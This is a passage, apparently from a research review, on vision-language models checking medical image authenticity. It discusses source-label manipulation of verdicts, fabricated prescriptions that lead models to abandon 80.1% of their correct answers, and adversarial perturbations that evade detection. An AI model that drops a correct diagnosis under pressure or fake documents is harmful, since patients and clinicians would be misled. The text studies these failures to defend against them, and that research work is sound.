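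Telling a model to ignore the source line helped little. For the largest MedGemma model, this instruction restored 1.8% to 28.3% of the verdicts that the AI-tool label had overturned. Showing the model only the image restored 91.8% to 96.5%. A longer procedure, which replaces suspicious fields with "Unknown" and checks whether the verdict changes, restored at least 99.2%.

Those recovery rates seem to come from authentic images only, because the number of overturned verdicts in each collection matches the number of authentic images that the model had accepted. On such a test, a model that called every image genuine would score 100%. Chiu and colleagues show that the procedure removes the influence of the label, but they don't show that the resulting judge can find forgeries.

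A correct judgement about authenticity may not protect the diagnosis either. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four open VLMs yes-or-no questions about medical images and then challenged their answers, sometimes by presenting a fabricated prescription. When the models were not told that the documents were synthetic, they abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers. In 915 conversations, a model rejected the false prescription and initially kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it changed the answer later.

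Adversarial perturbations are probably even harder for a VLM to detect than these forgeries. Chiu and colleagues' edited images contained visible false findings, while a perturbation may change each pixel by only one grey level. The attack may also disrupt the encoder that the VLM uses to process the image. If a hospital does use a VLM for this task, it should choose a different model from the one that makes the diagnosis and show it the image without the record. Ordinary software that can verify a signature should check the image's stated source.
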